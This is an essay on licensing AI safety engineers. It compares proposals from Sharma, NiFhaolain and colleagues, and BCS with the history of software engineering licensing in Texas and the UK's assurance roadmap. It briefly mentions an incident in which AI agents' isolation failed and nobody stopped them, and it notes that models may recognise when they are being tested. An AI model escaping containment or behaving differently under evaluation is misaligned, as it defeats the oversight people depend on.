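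He also argues that no single professional is strongest in every dimension, so companies should combine people with different strengths. A certificate for one engineer cannot show that a team has the right mix. California handles this better by requiring an audit team to be competent as a group, though the state does not check that competence in advance.

Judgement can be tested even when experts disagree. Trainee doctors have to examine patients, or actors playing patients, while experienced doctors watch and mark the trainees. Similarly, an examiner could give safety engineers SMIRK's published safety case and ask whether they would accept it. Candidates might reasonably disagree about the limit on missed pedestrians, but a good candidate should notice the gap in the test scenarios.

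## Should there be one licence for AI safety engineers?

The United States, Britain and the European Union do not require a licence for AI safety work as such. Some lawyers and computer scientists have proposed licences, but mostly for people who build or check AI in general.

### A licence to build AI

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), by a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest case for licensing. One of her main examples is the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose the disease or predict who would become seriously ill. One review she cites found none of 62 models fit for clinical use, yet hospitals had already started using such tools. Many of the errors were basic. She thinks engineers would have hesitated to sell these tools if doing so could have ended their careers.

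Under her proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence from a new federal board. Applicants would complete standard training and prove their competence, and licence holders would have to follow technical and ethical rules. Academic researchers and open-source volunteers would be exempt, just as a scientist who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but she leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model would. The board could also create several tiers of licence.

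Members of the public would sit on the board alongside engineers. The board would investigate complaints and could fine engineers, send them for more training or take away their licences. She suggests that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), should enforce the standards in case engineers go easy on each other. People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice. The court would judge the engineer against what competent engineers customarily do, which would protect someone who took proper care but whose model still made a mistake.

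The research exemption weakens the pandemic example. Researchers built many of the models in those reviews, and a hospital that tried one in a study might not have been using a commercial product. A licence would have covered companies that sold such models, but it is unclear how many of the failed models came from them.

### Saying no to an employer

Suppose the maker of stroke-detection software wants to launch it before anyone has tested it on patients over 80. Today a manager can overrule an engineer who objects, or give the job to someone else. If the profession's rules required the test, the engineer could reply that launching without it would be malpractice, and every other licensed engineer would have to give the same answer. Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give employers a financial reason not to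 pressure them. Engineers could also take their licences to a competitor. She told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that engineers could then dissent "without having to resign", but that licensing was "not a quick fix".

She also wants one person to take responsibility for each finished product. Her model is the investigation of the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to the design, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal is on a design is responsible for the whole structure. For an AI product, that responsibility would cover everything from the choice of data to the red teaming.

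A seal makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but the Kansas City engineers had licences when the walkways fell. So did the accountants who approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. A licence gives an engineer a reason to refuse, but a company can still look for someone who will agree. That reason is more useful when the rule is specific. "Test it on patients over 80" would settle an argument with a manager much faster than "make sure the model is aligned".

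### Licensing the person who signs

*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes licensing far fewer people, in a new profession with the working title of AI Architect. The law would require an architect to sign off certain AI systems, but others could still work on them without a licence. Architects would check the data, the model and any substantial change after release, and would be responsible for honest explanations of what the model does. If a bank's model refused someone a loan, the architect would have to give the real reason, even if the bank preferred a more flattering one.

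An architect's duty to the public would come before the employer's wishes, as it does for in-house solicitors. An architect dismissed for refusing to sign could claim wrongful dismissal. Architects would also carry insurance to compensate people they harmed. Ireland requires this insurance in 69 of its 229 regulated professions, and NiFhaolain and colleagues found that all 69 involve risks to health, safety or rights. They suggest governments start by requiring an architect for the AI systems they buy.

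BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, has called for a more professional AI industry without proposing a compulsory licence. At a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September 2026, its deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI with medicine and law, where she said society had learned "sometimes painfully" what happens without tested expertise and accountability (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). In a BCS survey, four out of five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. BCS members are probably keener on certification than the rest of the industry, since they have already joined a professional body.

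| | Sharma | NiFhaolain and colleagues | BCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would qualify | People who build commercial AI | The person who signs off a system | People who check AI systems |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes, for systems named in law | Not at first |
| Who would enforce it | A federal board and perhaps the FTC | A regulatory body and the courts | Nobody yet |

None of these proposals is specifically for AI safety engineers. Under the first, every builder would have to know about safety, but a hazard analyst who never trains a model might not need a licence. The AI Architect is closer to a safety engineer, because the architect judges whether a system is safe enough. But an architect who signed off on both a stroke detector and a car's brakes would need to understand both hospitals and roads. BCS's proposal includes auditors and testers, but perhaps not the engineers who design the safeguards.

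### Texas licenses software engineers

Programmers had a similar argument in the 1990s. Nearly every American state restricts who may use the title of engineer, and more and more programmers were calling themselves software engineers. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. It had no exam in the subject, so it relied on experience. According to Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, a post on a software company's blog, applicants needed nine references and 16 years of engineering experience, or 12 years with an accredited degree, or six with a doctorate.

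David Parnas, who had reviewed the shutdown software at Darlington for the Canadian regulator, favoured licensing. He argued in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (Parnas, 2002) that medical devices, factories and aircraft now depended on software, so the reasons for licensing other engineers applied to the people who wrote it. Nancy Leveson, whom Darlington's owner had hired, studied the same question for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) discusses whether a licence for people who write safety-critical software would be practical and whether it would protect the public.

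The ACM had come out against licensing in May 1999. Its council called the idea premature and did not think licensing would make software better or more reliable. Most of its advisers feared that the ACM's support would lead people to believe, wrongly, that engineers knew how to make software safe. Some advisers hoped licensing would help the field mature, as Sharma hopes it will for AI. The council decided that the possible harm outweighed any benefit, and preferred to support research and define what software engineers should know. The title of its published explanation, *Not Now, Not Like This*, left open the possibility that it would support licensing later.

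### An exam with 81 candidates

Supporters of licensing carried on without the ACM. The Texas licensing board, the National Society of Professional Engineers and two parts of the engineering association IEEE developed a licensing exam for software engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Ten state boards wrote letters in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Laplante, in *Safe and secure software systems*, predicted that at least ten states would require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and that probably all the others would follow within a few years.

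The exam began in 2013. NCEES, the national council that sets engineering exams for the state boards, counted 81 candidates in five sittings, or about 16 per sitting. Its rules require a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Two average sittings of this exam would have had about 32 candidates. The council's directors decided in February 2018 to end the exam. Only 19 people registered for that April's sitting, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

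NCEES mentions only that few people applied and that the number was unlikely to grow, but the reasons are fairly clear. Most software engineers are employees, whom the states largely exempt from licensing. Companies could also release software without an engineer's seal, which a civil engineer may need to get plans for a bridge approved. Candidates usually had to pass a general engineering exam first and work for several years under a licensed engineer, and few programmers worked for one.

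Canada instead restricts who can use the title "software engineer". NiFhaolain and colleagues note that every province and territory does this, but that each regulates the work differently. Regulators have had trouble because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development, so someone without a licence can do much the same work as a "developer". Restricting the title "AI safety engineer" would achieve even less, since the largest laboratories hardly use it.

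### Would an AI safety exam do better?

Licensing AI safety engineers would raise some of the same problems. Most of them are also employees, and a requirement for long experience, such as 16 years, would be even harder to meet because large language models have not existed that long.

A licence for AI safety engineers could avoid the software exam's other problems. It would not have to begin with an exam in general engineering. Far fewer companies develop frontier models than write software, so a state could more easily require a licensed person to sign each release. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028, and it could also require the lead auditor to hold a personal qualification. No law requires functional safety engineers to take exams, but they already do because employers and assessors value the certificates. The software exam attracted few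 candidates because no law required it and employers did not value it, and an AI safety exam in the same position would probably attract just as few.

### Britain starts with the checkers

The British government has chosen to start with people who check AI systems for other companies. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published that September, compares three ways of improving their work:

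- **Certify people** who have the right skills.
- **Certify processes**, such as a particular method of testing a model for bias.
- **Accredit firms** that can show they are competent.

The UK government thought that certifying people had the most potential in the near term. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive, and could suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not. One set of requirements for all firms would be hard to write because their services vary so much. But the disagreement about methods also makes it hard to decide what a certified person should know. The government accepted that setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature", and planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required. A certificate or register could come later, probably for auditors first.

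By June 2026 it had set up a consortium for an initial period of one year. BCS, which leads the group, lists the members in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. They include Britain's national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement. The consortium will work on the code and the skills framework, and will also work out what information companies should give the people who check their systems. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the field still had no agreed skills framework, no clear career paths and no professional body to set standards. In September, Logan was still describing the work as laying foundations. Britain therefore still had no qualification a year after the roadmap, although it had a group to design one.

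### Certify the company, the product or the engineer?

A government could also certify companies instead of licensing their engineers. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has been assessing the bodies that certify companies against it. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, such as those for handling incidents, but not that its pedestrian detector recognises children. Even so, many failures involve several teams. At OpenAI in July 2026, the agents' isolation failed and nobody stopped them in time, and licensing one engineer might not have fixed either problem.

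Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, argues that licensing companies or products would strengthen the largest companies, because engineers would have to work for whoever held the licences. An engineer with a personal licence, by contrast, could leave and start a rival. This is a fair point about competition, although the rival would still have to pay for the computers to train a frontier model.

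Certifying products has the advantage of examining the thing that could hurt people, as regulators already do for many medical devices. It works less well for a frontier model, which has no fixed use and may change every few months. California will register outside auditors from 2029. Registration should be quick and cheap, but the state will not test the auditors' competence.

Each industry could also have its own licence. An exam for engineers who design pressure trips would be easy to write, because the standards and calculations already exist. But an engineer who moved from plants to cars would have to qualify again, even in subjects that both industries use.

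Pilots qualify in stages. They learn navigation and weather once, then need a separate rating for each type of large jet they fly. AI safety engineers could take one exam in hazard analysis, safety cases and the statistics of testing, then earn an endorsement for cars, medical devices or frontier models. Britain's Cyber Security Council similarly has one standard of competence for the profession and a set of specialisms.

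Deciding how much to put in the common exam is hard. ENR's *Civil engineer license exam update focuses on specializations* reports that the American professional exam in civil engineering would drop its common section to leave more room for five specialisms, such as structures and transport. Practitioners had said that this better reflected the knowledge they needed. Civil engineering is much older and more settled than AI safety, so AI safety engineers might find even less to put in a common section. But civil engineers still have a common foundation, because they share much of a degree and usually an earlier general exam.

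### What could the exam ask?

Bryan Choi, a law professor who has written about treating software developers as professionals, doubts that AI engineers are ready for a professional standard of care, because they agree too little on what good practice is. Sharma replies that this is a reason to create a profession, because engineers would then have to develop standards. She points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work. The comparison is limited because doctors usually have clinical trials showing that a drug works, while nobody has equally good evidence that a frontier model will behave safely in all its uses.

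An exam could still cover mistakes that nearly everyone recognises, such as testing a model on its training data or counting reworded requests as independent tests. But there is no agreed answer on how far to discount a good result when the model seems to have recognised the test. A licence could therefore show that its holder avoids elementary errors, but not that they can make a frontier model safe. The ACM's advisers worried that the public would not notice the difference.

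### Who would it keep out?

Some of the most useful people in AI safety, such as virologists and former fraud investigators, are not engineers, and some people who are good at finding jailbreaks have no degree. A licence for everyone who builds or tests commercial AI could exclude these people. The Dublin proposal handles this better because only the person who signs needs a licence, though that person would still have to know when to trust a virologist's advice.

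Licensing can also protect the people who already have licences. Sharma gives the example of American cosmetologists, who on average need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards, meanwhile, often lack the money to investigate bad doctors. She would fund the AI board properly, give it equal numbers of practising and non-practising members, and rely on the FTC to challenge rules that unfairly restrict competition.

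These precautions would help, but many of the experts on frontier models work at a few companies. If they wrote the rules, they might require tests that only a company with thousands of chips could run. Academics, outside testers and safety engineers from other industries could balance their influence. In Britain, the organisations designing the new profession have interests of their own, since BCS awards professional qualifications and the British Standards Institution sells certification.

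### A licence outside its field

Suppose an engineer qualifies by working on car brakes, then signs off the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon. The signature might reassure a regulator even though the engineer had never studied biology. Codes of ethics usually tell engineers to work only within their competence, but engineers can follow that rule only if they recognise the limits of their competence, which is hardest in a field that is new to them.

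Endorsements would protect the public better if the law made an engineer's signature valid only in her own field. An airline cannot put a pilot in command of a large jet on her promise to be careful; she must be rated for that aircraft. An endorsement for frontier models would also have to expire quickly. An engineer who qualified in 2023 would have learned to test chatbots that answered one person at a time, and might not think to check whether 1,200 agents could message each other.
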